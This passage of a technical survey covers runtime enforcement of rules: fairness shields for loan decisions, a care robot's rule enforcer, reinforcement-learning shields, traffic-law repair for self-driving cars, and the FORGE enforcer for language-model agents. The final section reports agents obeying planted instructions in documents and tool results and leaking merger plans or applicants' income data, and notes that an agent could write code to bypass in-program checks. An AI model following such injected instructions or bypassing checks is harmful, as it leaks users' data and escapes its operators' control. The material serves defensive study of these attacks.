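| From group B | 3/5 against 2/5, gap 20 points | 3/5 against 1/5, gap 40 points |

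If the last applicant is from group B, the shield has to accept. If the applicant is from group A, both decisions break the rule. The shield doesn't control who applies next, so it should have kept the counts from reaching this state.

To avoid such positions, the shield works backwards from the horizon. It assigns each position $s$ a value $v(s)$, the lowest expected cost of the changes still to come. At the horizon, $v$ is 0 if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it isn't. Before that,

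$$v(s)=\sum_{x}\theta(x)\,\min\big\{\,v(s_{\text{keep}}),\; c+v(s_{\text{change}})\,\big\}.$$

The sum runs over every possible next input $x$, which consists of a group, a recommendation and a cost $c$, and has probability $\theta(x)$. The shield compares the positions it would reach by keeping or changing the recommendation, and chooses the option with the lower cost.

One applicant earlier, the lender had accepted 3 of 5 applicants from group A and 1 of 3 from group B, with two applicants still to come. We assume that every change carries a penalty of 1, that the two groups are equally likely, and that the two recommendations are equally likely.

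| Next applicant and recommendation | Cost if kept | Cost if changed | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accept | Infinite | 1 + 0.5 | Reject |
| A, reject | 0.5 | Infinite | Reject |
| B, accept | 0 | Infinite | Accept |
| B, reject | Infinite | 1 + 0 | Accept |

The 0.5 in the first two rows is the expected cost of the tenth decision after a rejection from group A. The average of the four best options is 0.75, so the expected number of decisions the shield will change from here on is 0.75. Rejecting a ninth applicant from group B has infinite cost because it would lead to the hopeless position described above.

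The gap depends only on the four counts, so histories with the same counts have the same $v$, and the shield needs to store that value only once. For 100 decisions, there are about 4.6 million combinations of counts. There are far too many histories to calculate $v$ separately for each, because every step has eight possibilities (two groups, two recommendations and two final decisions), which gives $8^{100}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$, histories. In general, the work grows no faster than the horizon raised to the power of the number of counters, rather than exponentially. Cano and colleagues computed a demographic parity shield for 100 decisions in about a second.

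A shield with wrong probability estimates in $\theta$ still keeps the gap within the limit, as long as it accounts for every input that can occur, but it changes more decisions than necessary. Henzinger and colleagues write that shields require precise knowledge of the probabilities, but the lender needs this only to change as few decisions as possible.

### What shields cost in accuracy

Cano and colleagues tested their shields on four standard datasets: Adult (where the task is to predict income), COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing. They trained classifiers using five methods, four of which are designed to reduce bias, and simulated each classifier with and without a shield. The limits ranged from 5 to 20 points.

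Without a shield, more than 40% of the runs broke the demographic parity limit after 100 decisions, and 65% broke the equal opportunity limit after 75. No run with a shield broke either limit, as the construction guarantees. How much the shields would reduce accuracy was still an open question.

For demographic parity with a 10-point limit, the average loss was at most 3.5% on three of the datasets, but 6.5% to 8.7% on Bank Marketing. The smaller of Bank Marketing's two age groups makes up only 2.6% of customers, so a run of 100 decisions includes two or three people from that group, and each decision about them changes the group's acceptance rate by at least 33 percentage points. The shield therefore has to adjust many decisions about the larger group.

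Enforcing equal opportunity reduced accuracy far more. With the same limit, the relative loss was about 2% to 3% on Bank Marketing, 16% to 20% on COMPAS and 52% to 60% on German Credit. These losses look like what a shield would produce by rejecting nearly everyone. In the German data, 70% of the applicants are good risks, so rejecting everyone would be right 30% of the time. The original classifiers were right about 75% of the time, so this would be a relative loss of 60%. The same calculation for Adult gives a loss of about 12%, and the measured losses were 8% to 12%.

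The guarantee would explain such behaviour. Suppose the shield accepts the first applicant and rejects the second, and both turn out to be good risks. If both came from group A, that group's acceptance rate among good risks is now 50%. If only one more good risk appears in the whole run, and that person is from group B, then group B's rate will be either 0% or 100%, and the gap will be 50 points. A shield that must respect the limit in every possible run has to allow for this unlikely one, so early in the run it can only accept everyone or reject everyone. Cano and colleagues computed their shields as if recommendations to accept and to reject were equally common, so the calculation did not favour accepting everyone, which would have required much less intervention on the German data.

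If this explanation is right, accepting a small risk of exceeding the limit would avoid most of the damage. A looser limit also helps. At 20 points, the loss on German Credit fell to between 25% and 38%.

### Repeated reviews

A lender may be reviewed repeatedly, and each review may cover all its decisions to date. Restarting the same shield after every review isn't enough. Suppose one applicant from group A and nine from group B apply in the first period, and the lender rejects them all. In the second period, nine apply from group A and one from group B, and the lender accepts them all. The gap in acceptance rates is zero within each period, but over both periods the lender has accepted 9 of 10 applicants from group A and 1 of 10 from group B.

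Cano and colleagues propose three ways to handle repeated reviews. They tested them on ordinary classifiers over ten periods of 50 decisions each.

| Variant | How it works | Runs within the parity limit | Runs within the equal opportunity limit | Accuracy loss for parity, 10-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Fair | Restarts the same shield every period | 95.7% | 100% | 2% to 9% |
| Static-BW | Keeps each group's acceptance rate within a fixed band | 83.1% | 56.4% | 6% to 12% |
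| Dynamic | Computes a new shield every period from all the counts so far | 100% | 100% | 0.5% to 2% |

Each variant guarantees the limit only if enough people from both groups apply. Static-Fair needs equal numbers of people from each group in every period. This never happened in the tests, so its good results there were not guaranteed. Static-BW works because a rate that stays between, say, 40% and 60% in every period also stays in that range overall. With a band 20 points wide, it needs at least five people from each group per period. If fewer apply, it doesn't intervene in that period, which explains its many failures.

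The dynamic shield requires

$$\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\le \text{limit}+\text{current gap},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the total numbers of applicants by the end of the coming period. If the current gap is zero and the limit is 20 points, ten people from each group are enough. The condition becomes easier to meet as the totals grow, since each new decision then moves the rates less. For the same reason, the dynamic shield sacrificed less accuracy in later periods. Its only drawback in these tests was that it had to be recomputed before every period, which matters for an advertising system that decides within milliseconds but hardly for a bank.

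### Energy shields

The shields above can go a long time without intervening and then take over completely. They also keep the gap just within the limit, even if the lender would prefer a smaller one in the long run. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) replaces the sudden takeover with random changes that become more frequent as the gap grows.

An energy shield has a preferred gap, called the pivot, and an energy function $\zeta$, which is zero at the pivot and rises on both sides. If a decision would move the gap away from the pivot, the shield reverses it with probability $\zeta(\text{gap})$. All other decisions stand. With a pivot of zero, the lender could use

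$$\zeta(g)=1-e^{-8.7\,g^2}.$$

The shield reverses 54% of the decisions that would widen the gap when the gap is 30 points, 29% when it is 20 points, and 8% when it is 10 points.

The gap settles where the assistant's bias and the shield's corrections balance. Suppose the assistant would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B if left alone. By the formula in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, the gap settles at 10 points if

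$$\zeta(0.10)=\frac{0.20-0.10}{1+0.20}=\frac{1}{12},$$

and the function above has this value. The shield then reverses one in twelve approvals in group A, which lowers that group's rate from 60% to 55%. It also reverses one in twelve rejections in group B, which raises the rate from 40% to 45%. In total it changes 5% of all decisions.

The final gap always lies between the assistant's own gap and the pivot, so a pivot of zero reduces the gap but never closes it. To close it, the lender would have to choose a pivot that slightly favours group B.

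The short-term guarantee is that, after an initial period, the gap stays within a wider tolerated range with high probability. In the long run, the gap converges to the chosen value. The general formula for the short-term guarantee is very cautious. For the lender, with equally large groups and a tolerated gap of 20 points, the formula's estimate of the risk of being outside the range at a given moment falls below 5% only after about 20,000 decisions. Cano and colleagues therefore calculate the risk exactly for the early decisions and use the formula only for later ones. They then search for the gentlest energy function that meets the lender's target.

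In their simulation with two groups, the energy shields met both the short-term and the long-term target. A simple shield that intervened only at the edge of the tolerated range met only the short-term target. If nobody knows the assistant's approval rates in advance, an energy shield for a single stream of decisions can estimate them as it runs and still reach its target, though a little more slowly. If the rates keep changing, for example because the lender retrains the assistant, no useful shield can guarantee convergence to one value, but a steep enough energy function still keeps the long-run average within a range.

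### Objections to changing individual decisions

A lender can equalize approval rates by approving every applicant or by rejecting every applicant. The German Credit results suggest that a strict guarantee can force a shield to reject everyone, even though a shield is designed to change as little as possible. A minimum approval rate would be a better safeguard. Static-BW already keeps each group's rate within a band, and a band of 40% to 60% rules out mass rejection as long as enough people apply. However, Static-BW lost more accuracy than the dynamic shield did, and in a bad year it could force the lender to approve loans that it expects to lose money on.

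Shields can also treat equally qualified people differently because of when they apply. In the example with two applicants left, the shield rejects anyone from group A and accepts anyone from group B, regardless of what is in their files. An excellent applicant from group A who applies ninth is rejected, but might have been accepted as the first applicant of the next period.

Cano and colleagues suggest a higher penalty for overruling a confident recommendation. The shield would then tend to change borderline cases, and to change them earlier to avoid high penalties near the end. Their experiments used the same penalty for every change, so nobody knows yet how much this would help. It can't help once only one decision respects the limit, because breaking the limit carries an infinite penalty.

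Energy shields make the timing matter less but add randomness to decisions. In the lender's example, each approved applicant from group A eventually faces the same one-in-twelve chance of losing the loan, however good their application is. If a rejected applicant asked why, the lender would have to say that the decision depended partly on a random number.

Baumeister and colleagues also monitor conditional statistical parity, which compares approval rates only among people who share some legitimate characteristic. For example, the lender could compare approval rates within each of five credit-score bands. A single shield for all five bands would need 20 counters instead of four, and 100 decisions could produce about $3\times10^{22}$ combinations of counts, far too many to store. Separate shields for each band would be easy to compute, but each would handle few applicants and have to intervene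 more often.

The lender can at least detect such cases. Using one of the rules from Henzinger and colleagues, a monitor can detect whenever two recent applicants from different groups had the same credit score but received different decisions. It would also flag many of the shield's own changes, which a loan officer could review. Cano and colleagues propose a similar review for systems that only advise people, where the shield corrects the recommendation before an expert sees it. The expert can then catch unreasonable changes but may overrule the shield, so the limit is no longer guaranteed.

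All of these tools need to know which group each person belongs to. Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that this information is often sensitive and plan to add formal privacy protection to FairMon. The lender could keep the group information from the assistant by storing it where only the monitor or shield can read it, but the lender might not be allowed to collect it at all.

Mistakes in the records also make the result less accurate. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the lender has recorded the wrong group for a random 10% of the people in each. Each group's measured approval rate then includes some people from the other group, so the two rates look closer than they are. When the monitor shows a gap of 20 percentage points, the true gap is 25.

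## How are safety and ethics rules enforced on robots and vehicles?

An enforcer for a robot or vehicle has to work out the facts from cameras and other sensors, and it has little time to do so, since a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second. An enforcer for loan decisions, by contrast, reads its facts from a database and can hold a decision for as long as it needs. Because machines can't stop instantly, a violation can also become unavoidable well before it happens, so enforcement methods for robots and vehicles differ mainly in how far ahead they calculate.

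### A care robot's exercise rule

De Sanctis and colleagues built SLEEC@run.time, an enforcer for SLEEC rules, and applied it to a robot that helps diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre with exercise and diet. The robot has nine rules. They settle, for example, who may see a patient's medical data and whether to wake a patient for a meal. One rule covers pauses in training. Slightly shortened, it reads:

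```
IF the patient is not exercising
    THEN show the next exercise after 1 minute
UNLESS the patient did too few repetitions
    IN WHICH CASE encourage the patient
UNLESS the robot has already encouraged the patient
    IN WHICH CASE ask the patient how to continue
UNLESS the exercises have caused physical problems
    IN WHICH CASE suspend the session and alert the nurse
```

If several exceptions are true, the last one listed applies. Suppose a patient stops after 7 of 10 repetitions, and the robot has already encouraged him once. The robot's camera counts the repetitions, and a monitor turns this and other readings into predicates. "Exercising" is false, "too few repetitions" and "already encouraged" are true, and "physical problems" is false. The enforcer then runs one step of a formal model of the rules. The second exception is the last true one, so the model outputs the obligation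 to ask the patient how to continue. Another component translates this obligation into tasks, such as showing the options "rest", "stop" and "continue" on the robot's tablet. The robot's own software carries out these tasks before anything else it had planned.

However, an exception can take effect only if all the exceptions before it are also true. If the patient completes all 10 repetitions and then reports knee pain, the first exception is false, so the robot still shows him the next exercise after a minute. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot tries encouragement before it interrupts a session. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program. To make pain override everything else, a rule writer would have to put it in a separate rule and exclude it from this one.

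To check the rules, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics, all of whom had published on SLEEC rules. The interviews led to a new rule for patients who complain of being tired, and to better handling of patients who want the door closed although the room is too warm. The experts disagreed about why the robot should withhold medical data when the patient hasn't consented. One considered this a legal requirement, while two saw it as protecting the patient's autonomy. All four worked in computing-related fields, so nurses and patients have yet to review the rules.

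De Sanctis and colleagues then ran 750 test cases with random values for the conditions, and the enforcer chose the prescribed action every time. A test program stood in for the robot's perception and movements and supplied the conditions directly. The result therefore shows that the software applies the rules as written. If a rule had prescribed encouraging a patient in pain to continue, the test would have counted that action as correct. The tests also did not cover errors in perception, such as a camera miscounting repetitions.

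The robot received each obligation an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and 104 milliseconds at most. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds of that time. The care robot has only 23 clauses. Evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it stayed below 300 milliseconds for rule sets with about 300 clauses.

De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, which took the right actions. The prototype doesn't yet support time limits, so the one-minute rest exists only in the model, as does a rule that gives the robot five minutes to wake a patient before it alerts a nurse.

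### Shields for agents that learn by trial and error

A car at 50 km/h travels about a metre in 76 milliseconds, a delay that doesn't matter in a conversation. Even an instant reaction can come too late if it starts only when the rule is about to be broken. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it gets there.

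Shields can also enforce safety rules in reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that were rewarded. Normally, the agent has to commit a violation, such as driving off a cliff, a few times before it learns to avoid it. A shield prevents this by working backwards from the violation, much as the fairness shields do.

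Suppose a robot drives along a row of squares towards a wall. Its speed, from 0 to 3, is the number of squares it moves per step. At each step it can brake (lower its speed by 1), keep its speed or accelerate (raise it by 1), and it then moves at the new speed. The rule is that it must never hit the wall.

The first round of the calculation removes every state in which all actions hit the wall immediately. At speed 3 with one free square ahead, for example, even braking would move the robot two squares. The second round removes every state in which each action either hits the wall or leads to a state removed in the first round. At speed 3 with two free squares ahead, braking takes the robot up to the wall at speed 2, and from there it can't avoid a crash. A third round removes nothing more.

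| Free squares ahead | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Safe | Lost (round 1) | Lost (round 1) |
| 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Lost (round 1) |
| 2 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Lost (round 2) |
| 3 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The safe states form the winning region $W$. In each state $s$, the shield permits only the actions that are certain to stay inside it:

$$\text{allowed}(s)=\{a : \text{every possible next state after } a \text{ lies in } W\}$$

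If the robot is moving at speed 2 with three free squares ahead, accelerating would take it right up to the wall at speed 3, without hitting it yet. That is a lost state, so the shield removes the option to accelerate. The robot can still brake or keep its speed.

A shield must keep the system safe in every possible case, including when things outside the system's control change. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, a 100-litre water tank has a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Up to 2 litres flow in per second, and possibly nothing flows out, so the level can rise by 6 litres before the valve may close. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though some water would usually flow out and the tank wouldn't overflow.

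A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. In the second case, the agent can rank several actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. When the shield replaces an action, the developer can either penalize the agent for its original choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Neither method guarantees that the trained agent will avoid unsafe actions by itself, so the shield has to stay on after training.

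Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in several small simulations. In two grid worlds with walls, bombs or a moving opponent, computing the shield took at most two seconds, and only agents without a shield broke the rules. A simulated car with a shield learned more quickly to drive around a block than one without, and it never crashed. The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training.

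A shield's guarantee depends on a model that includes everything the environment might do. The model can be coarse, but somebody has to build it. If the environment does something the model excludes, the calculation counts this as a win for the shield, which then permits every action. This makes sense mathematically, because no strategy can guarantee anything outside the model, but on a real robot it would be much safer to raise an alarm or stop.

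Sensor data can also arrive late. *Towards Responsible AI* extends shields to handle delayed observations and tests them in a driving simulator. There, the shields have to allow for every state the car and a pedestrian may have reached since the observation was made.

### Measuring how close a plan comes to a violation

The backward calculation takes far more computation in traffic. If a model distinguishes 100 positions and 30 speeds, one vehicle has 3,000 possible states and three vehicles together have 27 billion. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by checking only the car's planned path. It works with Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo predicts what other road users and traffic lights will do, plans a path for the next few seconds, and converts it into steering and braking commands. REDriver intercepts the path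 before this last step.

REDriver's rules use signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for quantities that change over time, such as speed or distance. For a car that isn't turning right, the Chinese red-light rule is roughly:

$$\square\big((\text{light}=\text{red}\,\land\,\text{distance to stop line}<2)\rightarrow\lozenge_{[0,3]}(\text{speed}<0.5)\big)$$

The square means "always" and the diamond means "eventually". The formula requires the car's speed to fall below 0.5 metres per second within three time steps whenever the light is red and the stop line is less than 2 metres ahead. The law contains none of these numbers. The formula comes from the earlier *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022), which translated 24 Chinese traffic laws and chose distances and time limits wherever the law relies on common sense. Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws in *LawBreaker*'s simulated tests.

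An ordinary formula is either true or false. In signal temporal logic it also has a robustness score, written $\rho$, which measures how far a path is from violating the rule. The main definitions are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(\text{speed}<c)&=c-\text{speed}\\
\rho(\neg\varphi)&=-\rho(\varphi)\\
\rho(\varphi\land\psi)&=\min\{\rho(\varphi),\rho(\psi)\}\\
\rho(\varphi\lor\psi)&=\max\{\rho(\varphi),\rho(\psi)\}\\
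\rho(\square\varphi)&=\text{the lowest value of }\rho(\varphi)\text{ over time}\\
\rho(\lozenge\varphi)&=\text{the highest value of }\rho(\varphi)\text{ over time}
\end{aligned}
$$

If the speed limit is 90 km/h and the car never exceeds 85, the score is 5. A score of zero or less counts as a violation. For more complicated rules, the score has no single physical meaning, because the minimum may compare a distance in metres with a speed in metres per second.

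### Repairing a planned path

Suppose Apollo is 44 metres from a stop line and plans to cross the junction. Sun and colleagues calculate the following scores for the red-light rule:

| Time | Distance to stop line | Predicted light | Score of the plan up to this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 44 m | Green | 42 |
| 2 s | 30.66 m | Yellow | 28.66 |
| 4 s | 19.17 m | Yellow | 17.17 |
| 6 s | 8.15 m | Yellow | 6.15 |
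| 8 s | 0.75 m past the line | Red | 0 |

The first four scores are the distance minus 2 metres, because the rule applies only within 2 metres of the line. The complete plan scores 0, so the car would run the red light in eight seconds.

REDriver intervenes when the score falls below a threshold, which is 10 in this example. It first finds the earliest point with a score below 10, which is at six seconds, when the score is still positive. Next, it calculates how strongly each quantity affects the score at that point. To do this, it replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations, since the originals are hard to differentiate. The distance to the stop line has a gradient of 0.5, meaning that an extra metre raises the score by half a point. The distance to the junction has the same gradient, while speed has almost no effect. To raise the score from 6.15 to 10, REDriver calculates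 a correction of

$$\delta=\frac{10-6.15}{0.5}=7.7\text{ metres}.$$

It therefore moves the planned position at six seconds back from 35.85 to 28.15 metres along the road. This raises the score at that point to 13.85, which is higher than necessary. Moving the car back 3.85 metres would have been enough, because the stop line and the junction are at the same place in this example, so moving back increases the distance to both.

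The repaired plan still puts the car 0.75 metres past the line at eight seconds, so taken literally, it still runs the red light. But to be at the new position after six seconds, the car has to slow down earlier, and Apollo keeps producing new plans, which REDriver checks again. Sun and colleagues prove that each repair raises the (smoothed) score. They don't prove that the score ends up above zero, so REDriver makes violations less likely but doesn't guarantee that it prevents them. A shield does guarantee this if its model is correct.

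### How many violations REDriver prevented

Sun and colleagues used a driving simulator to test REDriver in situations where Apollo was known to break the law. The most detailed test covered the traffic-light law at three junctions, with 100 runs for each setting.

| Lawful runs out of 100 | Apollo alone | REDriver, threshold 0 | REDriver, best threshold | REDriver, threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
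| Double-lined junction | 40 | 73 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction junction | 18 | 26 | 96 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 | 43 |

With a threshold of 0, REDriver sometimes intervenes too late. At 1.0 or above, it also changes many plans that were already lawful, because lawful plans often score exactly 1. The best threshold differed between junctions, and Sun and colleagues identified it from these same runs. A developer choosing one in advance should therefore expect somewhat worse results.

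The large improvements at the first two junctions came mainly from fixing needless stops rather than dangerous driving. Apollo sometimes stopped at a green light although it had room to pass, and the formal version of the law requires the car to keep moving. With REDriver it drove on, which also shortened the average trip through the double-lined junction from 71 to about 45 seconds. At the T-junction, heavy traffic sometimes caused Apollo to issue a stop command, which overrides the planned path, so repairing the path had no effect. Giving the stop command priority seems right, even though it lowers the number of lawful runs.

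Apollo broke 14 laws or parts of laws in the full set of situations. For seven of them, REDriver raised the share of lawful runs above 50%, Sun and colleagues' criterion for success. The simulator lacked the functions needed to test the other seven properly, such as fog lights. A 50% pass rate is a low standard for a traffic law, although the improvements of 30 to 56 percentage points were substantial.

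In the three junction tests, REDriver added little overhead, taking less than 2.5 milliseconds on average to check and repair a plan, and never more than 12. It changed between 2.5% and 9% of the plans with thresholds below 1.0, and 17% to 52% with higher thresholds. The average change was less than a metre.

### Repairing the driving strategy

REDriver relies on Apollo's predictions, so it can fail when they are wrong. *FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same research group, tested REDriver in eight difficult situations. REDriver prevented no violations in four of them. In one of these, Apollo entered a junction at a green light and hit a vehicle going straight ahead. Apollo had wrongly predicted that the vehicle would not get in its way and had decided not to yield, and REDriver could not reverse that decision.

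FixDrive gives Apollo new driving rules to follow on later trips. After a violation, it searches the recording for the violation and for the earlier moment when the robustness score first fell below a threshold. It sends pictures of both moments to GPT-4, an old OpenAI model, which writes a rule in *μDrive* (2024), a language for driving behaviour. Such a rule might set the car's planned speed to 30 km/h in a junction when the light is green and an obstacle is within 20 metres.

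With FixDrive's repairs, all runs in all eight situations were free of violations, but Sun and colleagues reported results only for repairs that worked. They generated 20 repairs for each situation and tested them in that same situation. The share that worked ranged from 15% to 100%. A low share is tolerable for a developer, since analysing a violation costs about $0.08 and takes less than 15 minutes. FixDrive can learn only from violations and near misses that somebody has recorded, so it complements REDriver but can't replace it. *AgentSpec* (2025), an enforcer for AI agents, can also apply FixDrive's rules while the car is driving.

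### Handing over to a backup driver

Another option is to switch to a different planner when the proposed path is unlawful, instead of correcting the path. *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) combines a planner trained by reinforcement learning with a rule-based backup. The trained planner handles normal traffic, and a checker calls the backup if the planned path would break the law. When the law changes, for example because a city reserves a lane for the Olympics, only the checker and the backup need the new rule, and the trained planner does not need retraining.

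The backup has to take over while it can still prevent the violation. A car that travels at 50 km/h and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop, so a handover 10 metres before a red light is too late. Liu and colleagues therefore require every path to end in a state from which the backup can obey the law. In practice, the car must end each path in its lane, at a legal speed and with no sideways motion. If neither planner finds a lawful path, the car continues along the last one that passed the check.

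These end states serve the same purpose as a shield's winning region, but Liu and colleagues chose them by judgement. They write that the backup can comply with most laws from such a state. They tested the method in two simulated scenarios. They also assumed that predictions about other traffic are correct, so the method shares REDriver's main weakness.

The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) reports that many planning systems check paths against formal rules, then reject unlawful ones or hand over to a safety supervisor. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a recovery planner takes over when a checker accepts none of the proposed paths. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) presents an enforcer for adaptive cruise control that corrects the controller's commands directly. If every available path breaks some rule, the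 planner needs a ranking of the rules, which is the subject of *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026).

Tests on physical vehicles suggest that such enforcers would have many violations to correct. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports on 20 automated vehicles in a Chinese competition. They drove on real roads among simulated road users, while a monitor in the trunk compared their paths with traffic law. More than half failed to yield properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians, and 85% crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. The monitor only recorded these violations, so the competition doesn't show how many an enforcer could have prevented.

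Robots controlled by language models need similar checks, because a user can ask them to do something dangerous. According to *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a system called RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that such robots carried out from 92% to below 2.5%. However, RoboGuard checks a plan before the robot starts, so a safe plan can become dangerous if somebody then steps in front of the robot.

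## How are rules enforced on language-model agents?

RoboGuard checks a whole plan in advance, but an agent that works with software acts through separate tool calls, so an enforcer can check each call just before it runs. A tool call is also easier to check than ordinary text because it specifies the tool and has fixed fields for details, such as an amount or a recipient, that a logical rule can be applied to.

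The check that enforces a rule has to run outside the model. A rule in the agent's instructions is only text for the model to read, and Microsoft points out that it arrives in the same stream as retrieved documents and other text that an attacker may control. A check inside the agent's program is stronger, but Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent able to write code could write code that bypasses it. Ordinary access control runs outside the agent, but it usually ignores the agent's earlier actions, so an agent that may read the customer database and send emails has all the permissions it needs to leak the database.

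*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports a small test of an agent with and without FORGE, the enforcer the paper presents. The agent, running on GPT-4.1-mini, an old and small model, had to summarise a document containing a hidden message. The message claimed that a compliance audit required the agent to send secret merger plans to an outside address. Without FORGE, the agent sent the plans in all five trials, although its instructions told it not to leak data. With FORGE, no plans went out in 15 trials, and the agent still completed a harmless email task every time.

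### How FORGE reaches a verdict

FORGE records events as a graph, with an arrow from each event to every later event it may have influenced. A tool's result depends on the call that requested it, and a message from the model depends on all the conversation history the model received. The graph is more precise than a plain log when several agents work at once. A log might list one agent's file access just before another agent's email even if the second agent never received the file's contents, but the graph would have no arrow between the two events.

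Suppose a loan officer asks the lender's AI assistant to summarise a report from an outside property valuer. The report contains a hidden instruction to email applicants' income data to an outside address, and the assistant follows it.

| Event | What happens | Untrusted influence? | Secret content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The officer asks for the summary | No | No |
| 2 | The assistant requests the valuer's report | No | No |
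| 3 | The report arrives | Yes | No |
| 4 | The assistant requests the income file | Yes | No |
| 5 | The income file arrives | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | The assistant tries to send the email | Yes | Yes |

When the assistant attempts the email, FORGE evaluates five Datalog rules:

```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, e2), Tainted(e2).

HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, e2), HasSecret(e2).

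Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The valuer's report is an untrusted input, so event 3 is tainted. The email depends on the report, so the recursive rule passes the taint on to the email. The `HasSecret` rules likewise mark the income file as secret and pass that mark on to the email. Since the email would also go to an outside address, the last rule derives `Deny`. FORGE blocks the email and returns a message to the assistant that the action depends on both outside data and sensitive data.

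None of these rules stops the assistant from mistakenly emailing income data to the wrong outside address if it has not read anything untrusted. The lender would need a separate rule for that. Both labels also remain for the rest of the conversation, so FORGE would block every later outside email, including harmless ones.

FORGE guarantees that no action with a `Deny` verdict is ever carried out, provided that two assumptions hold:

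- Complete mediation: every action that the rules cover passes through the enforcer before it has any outside effect.
- Faithful observation: the facts given to the rules correctly describe the events, their dependencies and the people involved.

Complete mediation means that no action may bypass the enforcer, which is the same condition Ferrando sets. FORGE intercepts tool calls in several common agent frameworks and web requests made through two popular Python libraries. It doesn't intercept network connections that the agent's code opens in other ways.

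Faithful observation fails if, for example, the lender's filing system labels the valuer's report as an internal document. The email is then not tainted, so it goes out. Missing arrows are equally dangerous, while extra ones only cause needless blocks. FORGE therefore waits before each verdict until its rule engine has received everything the action depends on. This wait can still fail to protect against missing arrows if one function starts several tasks at once and they send messages that FORGE hasn't recorded yet.

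### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

FORGE's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, and tool results can contain hidden instructions meant to redirect it. The agent was GPT-4o, another old model. For each set-up, they repeated the 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked runs five times. In every set-up below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

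| Added protection | Harmless tasks completed | User's task completed under attack | Attacks counted as successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with broad tags | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The broad tags follow the rules of FIDES, the earlier tagging system. Those rules forbid every action with consequences once the agent has read anything untrusted, which explains why the agent completed only a third of the harmless tasks.

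The provenance rules check each argument of a call separately. A recipient must come from the user's request or from trusted records. The user must also have asked for the kind of effect the call has, such as a deletion, and the target must be authorized. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file without naming it, FORGE finds the largest file in the file listing and compares it with the agent's choice. Agents completed nearly twice as many tasks under these rules as under the broad tags, with about the same level of security.

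AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocked every harmful call. Excluding those cases, 10 of 4,745 attacks (0.2%) succeeded against the provenance rules. In all ten, the agent recommended an attacker's hotel in its reply to the user, which involves no tool call. When the software didn't repeat the user's request, the agent also made three hotel bookings that the attacker wanted. The user had set a price limit, and FORGE followed its rules correctly in each case, but no rule checked prices.

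The agent completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks with FORGE than without it. FORGE blocked at least one action in 151 harmless runs, and the agent completed the task in only 36 of them. The tool filter, for which a language model picks the tools that the user's request seems to need, kept the agent more useful and still stopped most attacks. But it can't stop the misuse of a tool that the task requires, and the model may pick the wrong tools. FORGE's lower attack rate is probably worth the lost tasks for an agent that moves money, but the filter looks like the better choice for one that only plans holidays. An attacker who knows FORGE's rules might succeed more often than these standard attacks did.

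### Approvals, private details and security scans

FORGE can also enforce the order of steps in a workflow. Its developers tried this on MALADE, a group of agents that assess whether a drug causes a certain health problem. One of the agents queries a US government database of drug labels, and a rule required it to get a supervisor's approval first. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct either way, and FORGE increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds.

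However, after each block, FORGE prompted the agent to call the approval tool repeatedly until the tool granted approval. The test therefore shows that FORGE can require approval before an action, but the approval provides no protection if an agent can get it by repeating the request.

Two further case studies walk through scenarios without counting trials. OpenClaw, a personal assistant, normally uses one agent with a shared memory to serve several people. FORGE's developers split that agent into several, one for each kind of relationship. When a manager asked whether a user called Alex was free that week, the first draft of the reply mentioned doctor's appointments, a dinner with his parents and a failed client pitch. FORGE used a language model to check whether the draft gave reasons for his absence, and blocked the draft because it did. The second draft gave only the times. The rule is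 exact, but it relies on a learned model that could miss a cleverly worded reason.

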